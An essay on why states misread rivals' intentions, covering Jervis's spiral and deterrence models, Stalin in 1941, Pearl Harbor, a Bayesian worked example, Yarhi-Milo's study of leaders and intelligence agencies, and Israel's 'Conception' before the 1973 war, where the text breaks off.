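# Misjudging an adversary's intentions: how wrong threat assessments arise and shape planning

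## What counts as a failure to read an adversary's intentions?

Governments arm, make alliances and write war plans based on what they think a rival intends, but nobody can observe those intentions directly. Governments misjudge them either by seeing aggression that nobody has planned or by missing an attack that is coming. Historians, political scientists and retired intelligence officers have written at length about both mistakes, drawing mostly on the world wars and the Cold War.

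The Soviet Union made both kinds of mistake. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that the West might launch a surprise nuclear strike, and Yuri Andropov, who led the country in 1983, started an intelligence operation called RYaN to detect preparations for one. The West never intended such a strike, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. On 22 June 1941, German forces invaded and caught Joseph Stalin unready. He had received 87 separate, credible warnings, according to a count repeated in Steury's (2006) review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*.

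### Some terms, mostly from 1941

A *capability* is what a rival's forces could do, whatever its leaders want. By June 1941 the German army had massed near the Soviet border and could invade. An *intention* is what the leaders mean to do, and under what conditions. Hitler meant to conquer a farming empire in the east. The conditions matter as much as the aim. Western leaders took North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. The political scientist Robert Jervis concludes from newer evidence that Stalin approved the attack only because he was convinced the United States would not resist (Jervis, 2001, *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*).

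A *threat assessment* judges the danger an adversary poses from its capability and intentions. Stalin's assessment was roughly that the German army was strong, but that Hitler would attempt nothing until he had settled his war with Britain. An *estimate* is a formal written judgment by an intelligence service, such as an American National Intelligence Estimate. In a 1953 estimate, American analysts wrote that the Communist powers would probably accept an armistice in Korea if they faced a clear choice between that and a much wider war, but that it would be extremely hard to make the choice clear to them.

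*Declaratory policy* is what a government publicly says it would do, as distinct from what it plans. Germany's non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union, which Hitler broke within two years, was declaratory policy. A *planning assumption* is an unconfirmed belief that planners treat as true so that they can write a plan. Stalin's belief about Britain became one, and he concentrated on avoiding provocation, even letting German aircraft fly reconnaissance deep into Soviet territory.

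*Mirror-imaging* is assuming that a rival reasons as you would. Drawing on thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence* that analysts who lack firm evidence tend to decide that an attack would be irrational and therefore unlikely. Stalin could easily have reasoned this way about a German invasion of the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated, but whether he did is a guess.

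Capability and intention call for different evidence. Analysts can count tanks and watch troop trains, but they cannot count political decisions, and a government has to take few visible political steps before it attacks. Grabo nonetheless treats the political judgment about what the adversary wants, and what it will risk to get it, as decisive. *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009) describes how American Cold War planners often inferred Soviet intent from Soviet capabilities plus a worst-case scenario. This inference is unreliable because a government hoping for gain and a government afraid of loss may build the same army.

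Mistakes about capability can also occur on their own. Hitler told the Finnish leader Mannerheim in 1942 that he would have called anyone crazy who said the Soviet Union had 35,000 tanks. He added that he would have invaded anyway.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out the two directions of error as competing accounts of how wars start. A course handout on the book, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lays out the steps.

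In the deterrence model, weakness encourages aggressors. A government that underrates the danger offers concessions, hoping for better behaviour. The aggressor concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government changes course and threatens war, the aggressor does not believe it and makes another demand, and war follows. The government misjudged the effect of its concessions, and the aggressor misjudged the later threats. The standard example is the 1930s.

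In the spiral model, a government threatens a frightened rival and expects it to comply. The rival takes the threat as a sign of hostile intentions and becomes more belligerent. The first government takes this as proof that its threats were too mild, and adds to them. Two states that could have settled their differences may end up at war. The standard example is the outbreak of war in 1914.

Guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that stands firm because of the lessons of the 1930s will frighten a rival that only wanted to be safe, while one that offers reassurance because of the lessons of 1914 will embolden a rival that was probing for weakness. Since the right policy depends on which rival a government faces, *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) argues that advocates of firmness and advocates of reassurance disagree mostly about a particular state's intentions,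 and much less about theory than they suppose.

People guarding against the first risk can easily miss the second. Richard Perle, then a Senate aide, argued for building up arms whenever Soviet intentions were in doubt. If the Russians were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. His argument leaves out the chance that the weapons would alarm a Soviet Union with no plans to attack. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, made a similar mistake in 1950, as American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border. He said that China would not intervene to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still sure that they had given no cause for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility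 and did not correct their original mistake.

Jervis wanted governments to choose policies that would not fail disastrously if the governments had misread a rival, which meant combining firmness with believable reassurance. He conceded in 1988 that neither officials nor academics had worked out how to do this.

Some rivals fit neither model. MIT OpenCourseWare allows for aggressors who do not know they are aggressors, such as Wilhelmine Germany, and suggests that concessions may be safer with them than threats. Jervis describes a defensively motivated state that no reasonable concession can reassure. Conciliating it would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. He doubts that anything short of American withdrawal from Western Europe could have made Stalin feel secure. A government could therefore read such a rival's motives correctly and still choose the wrong policy.

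The models also do not closely fit the wars that inspired them. Jervis thinks that the Second World War would have come even if Hitler and his opponents had understood each other, because both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. He is also not certain that the British misjudged Germany in 1914. Mounting tension does not prove that a spiral is at work, either. The United States and Japan grew steadily more hostile through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. But their escalating moves mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, since Japan would not give up dominating China and the United States would not let it succeed.

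An error about intentions therefore matters only if it can lead to war. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, lists several ways this can happen, including failed coercion or appeasement, arms races, pre-emption (striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to strike) and failure to prepare.

### Wrong estimates, ignored estimates and bad luck

People tend to call any surprise an intelligence failure, but the phrase covers quite different events.

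Sometimes the estimate is wrong and the analysts could have done better. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts judged that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons of mass destruction. In a 2006 review, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive has published, the CIA faulted its own analysts for not looking at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship".

Sometimes the estimate is right but the leader rejects it. Steury puts Stalin's surprise in this class, arguing that his intelligence services served him well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them. Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence in 1939–40, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that did not suit Stalin's preconceptions, and his career prospered. Leaders in other political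 systems also ignore intelligence, though by less drastic means. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, holds that those in authority often dismiss correct estimates, and that one therefore cannot separate failures of intelligence from failures of policy. Grabo similarly considers a warning useless until it has convinced the person who must act.

Even in this case, the evidence was less clear than a count of 87 warnings suggests. Kirill Anderson, interviewed in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, points out that the warnings named different dates for the attack and that Soviet agencies sometimes contradicted each other. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, also allows for inconsistencies in what reached Stalin. Steury himself thinks Murphy was too quick to treat every report as a warning, since some of the German troop movements of July 1940 may have been unrelated to an invasion.

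Sometimes a reasonable estimate turns out wrong. If an analyst gives an attack a 90 percent chance and it does not come, that single outcome does not show that the analyst misjudged the odds. Judging that would take many similar cases, and there are too few similar international crises. The attacker may also change the date. Hitler repeatedly postponed his offensive in the west in the early months of the war, often at the last minute, so warnings that were valid when informants passed them on looked false once the date had passed. When the Germans attacked on 10 May 1940, the French and Dutch had not alerted their forces.

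Jervis therefore separates two standards for judging an estimate, whether it later proved true and whether it was a reasonable inference from the information available at the time. Estimates often meet one standard and fail the other. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, correctly predicted soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. It is not clear that he had more evidence or better arguments than the military officials who disagreed, and he himself explained that he "knew the Germans better".

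By these standards, the Iraq estimate is a mixed case. Iraq had a long record of what the CIA's reviewers called "cheat and retreat". Time reported that the reviewers found this record made it hard for inspectors and analysts to believe Iraq when it changed course and began disclosing information. Analysts had good reason to distrust Iraq, but it is harder to excuse them for not asking why a frightened regime might continue to look guilty.

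### Finding out afterwards

Judging that a government misread an adversary requires knowing what the adversary intended. Jervis argues that conduct alone seldom reveals this. If it did, governments would recognise a mutual misunderstanding while they were in it. Historians therefore look for evidence in the archives. One historian of the Eastern crisis of the 1870s thought that even the most anti-Russian member of the British Cabinet would have relaxed if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to the Russian ambassador in London.

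After a war, the victor can examine the defeated side's intentions sooner. The United States created the Iraq Survey Group in May 2003 to investigate Iraq's weapons programmes, according to a CIA account. In 2004 the FBI interviewed the captured Saddam Hussein 20 times and had five further conversations with him. These sessions may be the best evidence of his thinking, though a deposed ruler has his own reasons for what he tells his captors.

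Official inquiries are another source. According to an editorial note posted by the National Security Archive, American agencies disagreed so sharply about the Soviet war scare of 1983 that a presidential advisory board reopened the matter in 1990. Scholars still disagree. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles disputes the common view that a NATO exercise in November 1983 brought Soviet leaders close to a pre-emptive war.

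Better records may still not settle an adversary's motive. Stalin placed his troops far forward in 1941, and writers have explained this as preparation for his own attack on Germany, as a plan to pre-empt Hitler's, and as a show of force meant to buy time. The documents now in print are a selection, and Steury suspects that nobody may ever settle what Stalin believed. Whether the motive for putting Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 looks offensive or defensive depends on how far back one traces it. Nikita Khrushchev wanted them partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which sounds offensive, but he wanted that pressure largely for reasons that sound defensive, to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

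Hindsight also distorts judgements of failure. Investigators can read everything, including foreign press reports that nobody translated in time and papers that never reached the right desk. Grabo defends analysts by pointing out that a post-mortem draws on far more information than anyone could have used during the crisis. Investigators also know the outcome, so they can easily tell which reports mattered.

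Cases in which nothing happened rarely get a post-mortem. As Grabo puts it, "A non-event attracts no attention". An accurate warning may even look like a mistake, because an attacker who has lost surprise may call off the attack. Counting right and wrong predictions does not help much either. Betts repeats a story about a British official who boasted that he was "only wrong twice" after denying every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950.

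Scholars have studied wars far more than quiet relationships, so they know little about whether states at peace read each other accurately. This weakens some general claims about misjudgment. Jervis believes that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. His psychological reasons are plausible, but he supports them with examples rather than a count of cases. Grabo writes that in probably every warning failure somebody was right and did not get a proper hearing, and that the minority was right more often than not. One would expect roughly this result in a list made up of failures. A fair test would also count the dissenters who predicted attacks that never came, but records of them are much scarcer.

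## How do assessors infer intentions, and where does the inference go wrong?

A careful assessor with excellent sources may still be unable to find out what a rival intends. Only a few people know those intentions, which can change within days, and a government planning an attack has good reason to hide them. Japan's aircraft carriers sailed for Hawaii on 26 November 1941 with orders to turn back if talks in Washington succeeded, and the Japanese government did not finally decide on war until 1 December. Even a well-placed spy in Tokyo in mid-November could have reported only that Japan would probably fight if the talks failed.

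Assessors usually judge an adversary's weapons better than its intentions. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) quotes George Tenet, a former CIA director, as saying that from the mid-1960s American intelligence knew roughly how many warheads and combat aircraft the Soviet Union had, and where. Analysts had much more trouble working out why the Soviets needed so many.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

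Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known account of this difficulty in her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). A *signal* is evidence that points to what the adversary will actually do, and *noise* is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. According to the summary by Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018) in *Roundtable 10-15*, she argued that the attack surprised American officials because they could not tell the valuable signals they had from the noise.

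American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. In one of them, sent in September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships at Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast, so it might simply have wanted to keep track of the US Navy. Anyone who knows about the attack, however, will see a bombing plan in the message.

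Much of the noise was accurate. On 27 November the Navy Department warned its Pacific commanders to expect a Japanese attack within days, and named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. Japan invaded all three in December. Because officials correctly expected an attack in South-East Asia, they had less reason to look for another one in Hawaii.

The army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb. When radar operators picked up incoming planes on the morning of 7 December, the officer they telephoned assumed these were American bombers due from California.

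Wohlstetter thought that officials who fail in this way are often "honest, dedicated, and intelligent men". If so, no government can expect to avoid such surprises altogether, as Betts also concluded.

### Cheap words and costly actions

An assessor can discount some uninformative evidence by asking what the rival would be doing if it had different intentions. A government that wants peace will say so, but so will a government that wants its victim to relax. Such statements therefore reveal very little, and theorists of signalling call them *cheap talk*. They advise observers to look for *costly* actions, which use up resources that a government cannot recover or limit what it can do later. Withdrawing an army from a foreign war is one example. Another is signing an arms treaty with effective inspections, since a government that planned to cheat would not want to be inspected.

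Actions that require sacrifice can still mislead assessors about a government's intentions. A government may make concessions because it is short of money, without changing its long-term aims. American intelligence analysts explained Soviet concessions this way in the late 1980s.

### How far should one piece of evidence move a belief?

Bayes's rule gives the exact answer, provided that one can supply the numbers. Suppose that observers will see a mobilisation with probability 0.9 if the rival is planning an attack, and with probability 0.3 if it is not. An assessor who starts with probability *p* that the rival is planning an attack should, after seeing a mobilisation, believe it with probability

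0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)).

The part before the division sign covers mobilisations that come before an attack, and the part after it covers all mobilisations.

An assessor who starts with a 5 percent estimate that the rival is planning an attack expects such a plan in 50 of 1,000 situations like this one. A mobilisation will appear in 45 of those 50, and also in 285 of the 950 situations in which the rival plans nothing. Only 45 of the 330 mobilisations involve a planned attack, so an assessor who sees one should raise the estimate to about 14 percent. A colleague who starts at 60 percent and does the same calculation should move to about 82 percent.

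Now suppose the rival holds frequent exercises, so that observers see a mobilisation with probability 0.6 even when it plans no attack. A mobilisation then raises the sceptical assessor's estimate of the probability of attack only from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

| Starting belief | Mobilisation, exercises rare | Mobilisation, exercises frequent | No mobilisation, exercises rare |
|---|---|---|---|
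| 5% | about 14% | about 7% | under 1% |
| 60% | about 82% | about 69% | about 18% |

The two assessors saw the same mobilisation and reasoned correctly, but they still disagree widely about the danger because they started with different beliefs. One mobilisation is not enough evidence to settle their disagreement, and the disagreement is not evidence that either of them is biased.

Evidence is *diagnostic* when it is much more likely under one account of the rival's intentions than under another. Here a mobilisation is three times as likely if an attack is coming, so seeing one triples the odds of an attack. The absence of a mobilisation is more informative, since it is seven times as likely if the rival plans no attack. An attacker therefore gains a great deal by hiding its preparations. If the rival exercises frequently, a mobilisation multiplies the odds of an attack by only one and a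 half. A rival can deliberately make mobilisations less informative by exercising until nobody reacts, and Israel's false alarms before the 1973 war had a similar effect.

More evidence should bring the assessors' estimates closer together. If they saw three independent signs, each as diagnostic as the first mobilisation, the sceptic would reach about 59 percent and the colleague about 98 percent. The signs must be independent, though, because ten reports of the same troop trains provide little more evidence than one.

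Real assessors have to guess the 0.9 and the 0.3 from a handful of past crises and their general picture of the rival. Most of the psychological errors occur when they make these guesses.

### Jervis's hypotheses on misperception

Jervis's 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception* lists fourteen ways decision-makers are likely to misread other states. He developed many of them in his 1976 book.

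The most general source of error is that people fit new evidence to what they already believe. Jervis did not think this unreasonable in itself, since anyone who gave up a well-supported view at the first contrary report would never hold a view for long. The mistake is to treat ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of an attack at 60 percent and takes a routine exercise for a mobilisation because an attack already seems likely. An assessor who then raises the estimate to 82 percent has counted the same suspicion twice. Jervis also argued that contrary evidence is less likely to change people's minds when it arrives bit by bit than when it arrives all at once.

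General Charles Willoughby, Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief in the Korean War, is an extreme case. When American troops captured Chinese soldiers in 1950, Willoughby insisted they were North Koreans. Once Chinese units had obviously entered Korea, he said they were volunteers. He was also protecting a commander who disliked bad news, so his errors were probably not all honest.

Decision-makers also tend to see a rival as more centralised and better coordinated than it is. They know how muddled their own government's policymaking is, but they see only the results of their rival's. An accident, a local commander's initiative or an arrangement that nobody has bothered to end can look like part of a plan. In 1979, reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused a panic in Washington that faded only when officials realised the brigade had been there since 1962.

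People also overestimate their own influence on a rival. They credit their own policy when the rival does what they want, and blame its character or internal politics when it does not, as American leaders did when China intervened in Korea. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, overestimated his influence in September 1938, when he told his Cabinet that he had established "some degree of personal influence over Herr Hitler".

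Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott put more weight on the personalities of particular leaders. Their book *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017), which Jervis and colleagues review, gives a large role to the *need for cognitive closure*, a wish for a firm answer and a dislike of leaving a question open. A leader with a strong need for closure seizes on an early answer and then resists anything that might reopen the question. They find this need in Stalin before the German invasion, along with a strange admiration for Hitler, and attribute MacArthur's failure to foresee China's intervention partly to narcissism. On their account, honest and intelligent analysts often had the right answer, but a few people at the top blocked it. This makes surprise look less inevitable than in Wohlstetter's account, because a government could choose different people or screen them better.

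Bar-Joseph and McDermott compared failures with later decisions in the same wars, which few earlier writers had done. In the autumn of 1941 Stalin accepted intelligence that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia, and he moved troops west in time to defend Moscow. They argue that he had learned to control his need for closure. The reviewer Erik Dahl was not persuaded, because the main evidence for this learning was that Stalin rejected the earlier warnings and accepted the later intelligence. Another reviewer, Jeffrey Friedman, pointed out that deciding an attack will not come is a different kind of judgment from deciding that one will. German armies near the capital would also have made any leader think more carefully.

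It is also hard to show that any of these mechanisms caused a particular error. Someone who dismisses a warning may be biased, or may have thought the threat only 5 percent likely before the warning came. Comparing people who saw the same evidence at the same time is a better test.

### Yarhi-Milo's comparison of leaders and agencies

Yarhi-Milo asked which evidence leaders and intelligence agencies use to judge an adversary's long-term political intentions. She sorted their judgments into three categories. An *expansionist* state is determined to extend its power. An *opportunistic* state wants to extend its power and may have plans to seize a chance, but holds back when it expects to lose a lot by acting. A *status quo* state wants only to keep its relative position.

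She tested several explanations of how people reach these judgments. According to the *capabilities thesis*, they look at the size and growth of the adversary's forces compared with their own. They may assume the worst about any strong state, or they may see building weapons as a costly signal of hostility because it is expensive. According to the *behaviour thesis*, they look at costly actions other than building or cutting forces, such as invading a weaker country or leaving one, joining or quitting a binding international institution, and signing an arms control agreement. An arms treaty can help to test which explanation is right. Observers who go by capabilities should change their view when the adversary scraps its weapons, while those who go by behaviour should change it when the adversary signs.

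Yarhi-Milo's 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*, adds a *military doctrine thesis*, as Global Policy's *Book Review* notes. Under this thesis, observers consider whether the adversary plans to use its forces offensively or defensively.

Her own explanation, the *selective attention thesis*, predicts that leaders and intelligence agencies will attend to different things. Leaders judge credibility subjectively, by their existing view of the adversary and their own theories of how states behave. A leader who thinks that governments start wars to distract an unhappy population will watch for riots, while a colleague without that theory will ignore them. Leaders also favour *vivid* information, which is concrete, personal and emotionally involving, especially what they learn from meeting the other leader. Armed forces live in identifiable bases and have to exercise, so intelligence agencies can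 track them for years and become expert on them. When asked about intentions, the agencies draw on that expertise.

The study covers Britain's view of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the second Reagan administration's view from 1985 to 1988. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. In each case she checked whether beliefs changed when a thesis predicted they would, and whether the people involved gave the reasons it predicted. Some of the tests should have been easy for the rival theses to pass. If leaders judged intentions mainly by capabilities, this should have been clear in their response to German rearmament in the 1930s. If they relied mainly on costly behaviour, it should have been clear in their response to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions.

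### Chamberlain and Hitler

Vansittart, the Foreign Office official who distrusted Germany from the start, based his warnings on its past actions, Hitler's writings, German broadcasts and teaching, and the militarisation of German society. Theorists would call much of this cheap talk, but it was addressed to Germans, which may have made it more informative than assurances to foreigners.

In March 1936 German troops moved into the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. Vansittart and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, concluded that Germany would not respect its treaties. Chamberlain, a Cabinet minister at the time, did not change his view, either then or when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. He reasoned that Hitler's policy was to bring all Germans into the Reich and leave out other nationalities, so seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia would contradict it.

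Chamberlain met Hitler three times during the crisis over the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where most of the country's Germans lived. In September 1938 he wrote to his sister that, despite the hardness in Hitler's face, he was a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of the Cabinet thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, changed his mind during the crisis. Over the winter, intelligence reports that Hitler was thinking of attacking the West alarmed most of the Cabinet, but Chamberlain preferred the reassurances of Nevile Henderson, his ambassador in Berlin.

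In March 1939 Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Chamberlain gave up on dealing with Hitler. Halifax explained that the invasion counted for so much because Germany had never before used its shock tactics to dominate people who were not German. In Bayesian terms the invasion was highly diagnostic, because a Hitler with limited aims would not have done it. But Hitler had also broken a promise made to Chamberlain in person. Chamberlain told his sister that he could not deal with Hitler "after he had thrown all of his assurances to the wind". Yarhi-Milo thinks that both Chamberlain's humiliation and the cost of the action mattered.

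The Chiefs of Staff, whose reports combined the work of the three services' intelligence branches, judged the likelihood of war by the progress of German rearmament. In late 1937 they thought the German General Staff would probably not consider its army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but it went to war in September 1939. Counting divisions could help them estimate when Germany would be ready by British standards, but they could not use the count to predict when Hitler would decide he was ready enough.

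This case offers the weakest evidence of the three about the agencies, as Yarhi-Milo acknowledges. The Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff seldom had to discuss German intentions.

### Carter and Brezhnev

Jimmy Carter and his two main foreign policy advisers watched the Soviet Union build up its forces. The Americans estimated that by 1980 or 1981 Soviet missiles would be able to destroy about four-fifths of American Minuteman missile silos. None of the three used the build-up to explain his view of Soviet intentions. When Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, did mention the build-up to Carter, he wrote that he did not know why the Soviets were doing it.

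Carter's advisers argued about Soviet behaviour, above all in Africa. In February 1978 Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, with no mention of military capabilities. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia drive out a Somali army, Brzezinski saw the intervention as part of a larger plan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were taking advantage of opportunities as they arose. Brzezinski had come into office with the more hostile view of the Soviet Union, so each man interpreted the intervention much as his earlier views would have predicted. Carter wavered but continued to describe Soviet aims as opportunistic.

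Carter said that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his opinion of the Soviets' ultimate goals more than anything else they had done during his time in office. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June, and had told Congress that they now had a better sense of each other "as leaders and as men". According to Global Policy, he had also personally asked Brezhnev to stop intervening in Africa, and he took the invasion as a rejection of that request. Brezhnev explained that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter found insulting to his intelligence. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, whom Yarhi-Milo cites, think Carter exaggerated how far the Soviets had aimed the invasion at him.

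Carter had other grounds for alarm. He noted that the Soviets had not used their own forces on this scale outside the Warsaw Pact before. Yet Vance saw the same invasion and called it an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. Its costliness to the Soviets therefore cannot explain why Carter changed his mind and Vance did not.

American intelligence agencies also disagreed with each other. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviets were opportunistic, while the military agencies thought they were expansionist. But they all inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet strength. Agencies that believed the Soviets were confident in their power expected more aggression, and those that rated Soviet power lower expected less. In a 1978 estimate, analysts wrote that Soviet assertiveness would probably last as long as Moscow saw its own strength growing and the West's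 declining.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan began his second term in 1985 believing the Soviet Union was expansionist. By the end of May 1988 he was saying that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. In the meantime, American defence officials thought Soviet military power was still growing, and they did not change their view of the overall balance until late 1989.

Several of Gorbachev's actions involved sacrifices. In 1987 he accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required unequal cuts. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan in the spring of 1988, and the withdrawal persuaded Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, that Moscow had abandoned its doctrine of never giving up a communist state. Gorbachev also proposed competitive elections, secret ballots and an independent judiciary.

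Reagan also gave a good deal of weight to personal impressions and small gestures. He met Gorbachev at four summits, came to regard him as a friend, and cited his liking for him as a reason for his new view of Soviet aims. He had privately handed Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of them began to receive exit permits. A superpower gives up almost nothing by letting a few people emigrate, but granting such a request can still be informative, since it shows at least that the other leader is willing to oblige.

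Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until late 1987, never changed his mind about Soviet intentions. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had abandoned its "long-term aggressive designs". He had spent less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz had, and he thought that Gorbachev's commitment to communism mattered most.

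The intelligence agencies revised their view of Soviet intentions only in mid-1989, about a year after Reagan. Throughout 1987 and 1988, analysts described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics to relieve the Soviet economy and slow Western rearmament while Soviet goals stayed the same. Even in an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. They had overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, which Yarhi-Milo thinks contributed to their overestimate of Soviet hostility. Their reasoning was also partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces and then used the projections to infer intentions.

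Reagan and Shultz paid little attention to these estimates. Leaders' intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports, as Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016) in *Q&A*. Some intelligence officials accepted this. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled that he had never met Brezhnev, so he had to allow that Carter might understand Brezhnev better than the analysts did.

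### How strong is the evidence for selective attention?

The best-supported finding is that leaders in all three cases did not treat weapons counts as their main evidence of intentions, even in Britain's case, where the adversary was rearming extraordinarily fast. The behaviour thesis fits the cases better, since leaders constantly argued about what the adversary had done, but it doesn't explain why they disagreed so much about which actions were evidence of its intentions.

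The role of personal impressions is harder to isolate. Carter and Chamberlain each changed their minds after an invasion that was costly and also felt like a betrayal, so we cannot tell from their cases how much the cost and the sense of betrayal each contributed. Likewise, Reagan warmed to Gorbachev while Gorbachev was making real concessions. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler in September 1938 is the clearest example, because his personal impression outweighed a record of costly actions pointing the other way.

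Selective attention is also a rather flexible theory. Yarhi-Milo concedes that it cannot predict when a leader will change his mind, only that some leaders are more likely to than others. She argues against the Bayesian account because a Bayesian must change his view at least a little when contrary evidence arrives, and Weinberger did not change his at all. But suppose Weinberger thought a committed communist in economic trouble would sign the treaty and leave Afghanistan anyway. He would then have considered those actions equally likely whether or not Soviet aims had changed, and under Bayes's rule he should have kept his view. He may have updated correctly from a poor theory of Soviet conduct.

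Both the capabilities thesis and selective attention predict that agencies will infer intentions from weapons, so only the different habits of leaders favour selective attention. The type of document may also exaggerate how much agencies relied on weapons, since many of the American estimates were about Soviet strategic forces and would naturally discuss missiles at length. Yarhi-Milo reduced this problem by analysing only the passages about intentions, but analysts writing a report on nuclear forces would still naturally connect those forces to Soviet intentions.

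She did not try to judge whether leaders or agencies were right, so the study gives no general reason to trust either. Global Policy concludes from it that personal diplomacy can effectively influence how others see a state. It worked for both Hitler and Gorbachev, so a pleasant meeting is weak evidence of peaceful aims, because a leader planning a war can be pleasant too.

All of Yarhi-Milo's observers were leaders and officials of Western democracies, because she could not find adequate records elsewhere. In *Image of the Enemy*, Manosevitz reviews a collection of case studies that includes the Soviet Union, Israel and Pakistan. Its contributors also find that cognitive, organisational and political factors influence how leaders and intelligence services see their enemies. Their findings make it less likely that the problem is limited to Britain and the United States, but they do not test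 whether leaders elsewhere rely on personal impressions while their intelligence agencies rely on weapons counts.

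## Why did Israel misjudge its enemies' intentions in 1973 and 2023?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, attacked on 7 October 2023. Before both attacks, Israel had seen a good deal of the enemy's preparations, but its intelligence chiefs were confident that the enemy did not intend to start a war.

### An argument with one false premise

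Israelis called their view of Egypt and Syria "the Conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the war, it held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its air force at the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. Since Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, by this reasoning neither country would attack.

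The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the premises were true. Egypt did lack the aircraft, and Syria did attack at the same time as Egypt. The false premise was that Egypt would not fight without the aircraft. That made sense if Egypt wanted to defeat Israel, but President Anwar Sadat wanted a political success and thought he could get one without a military victory. He planned to send his army across the Suez Canal to hold a strip of land on the far side, where its anti-aircraft missiles could protect it without any need to bomb Israeli airfields.

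The mistake about Egypt also led Israel to misjudge Syria. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, chief of staff David Elazar told the Commission he had repeatedly said that Syria would not attack alone. He was right, but this was reassuring only as long as Egypt stayed out.

The premise about Egypt may have come from an Egyptian source. *Israel's Wars*, a history of the conflict, traces it to documents that one of Sadat's closest aides passed to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. If the documents were genuine, the Israelis had good evidence for their belief but kept holding it after Sadat had changed his mind. The book also claims that the aide became a double agent and misled the head of the Mossad about the hour of the attack on the eve of the war. This is harder to accept, because he would have served Sadat better by not mentioning an attack at all.

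### From earlier alarms to "low probability"

Israel had expected fighting before. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a meeting on 1 December 1972 that Golda Meir, the prime minister, called after reports that Egypt might break the ceasefire. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, thought that Egypt planned to start local shooting along the canal early in 1973, and that Syria would almost certainly join in. This did not happen. The army raised its alert again in the spring of 1973, and again no attack came, so another build-up in the autumn caused less alarm than the first.

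In the days before Yom Kippur in 1973, Israeli military intelligence received many warning reports. Egypt and Syria had placed larger forces than ever before along their fronts with Israel. Analysts explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. Elazar, the chief of staff, testified that military intelligence had seen such drills before and knew what they looked like.

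Two days before the attack, no more than 7 percent of Egyptian officers knew that it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Anyone listening in on an ordinary Egyptian unit would therefore have heard officers who sincerely believed they were on an exercise. The size of the deployment was better evidence of an attack than anything these officers said. At least one Israeli intelligence officer warned that Syria would attack, but his superiors reprimanded him, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, which draws on the Commission's records.

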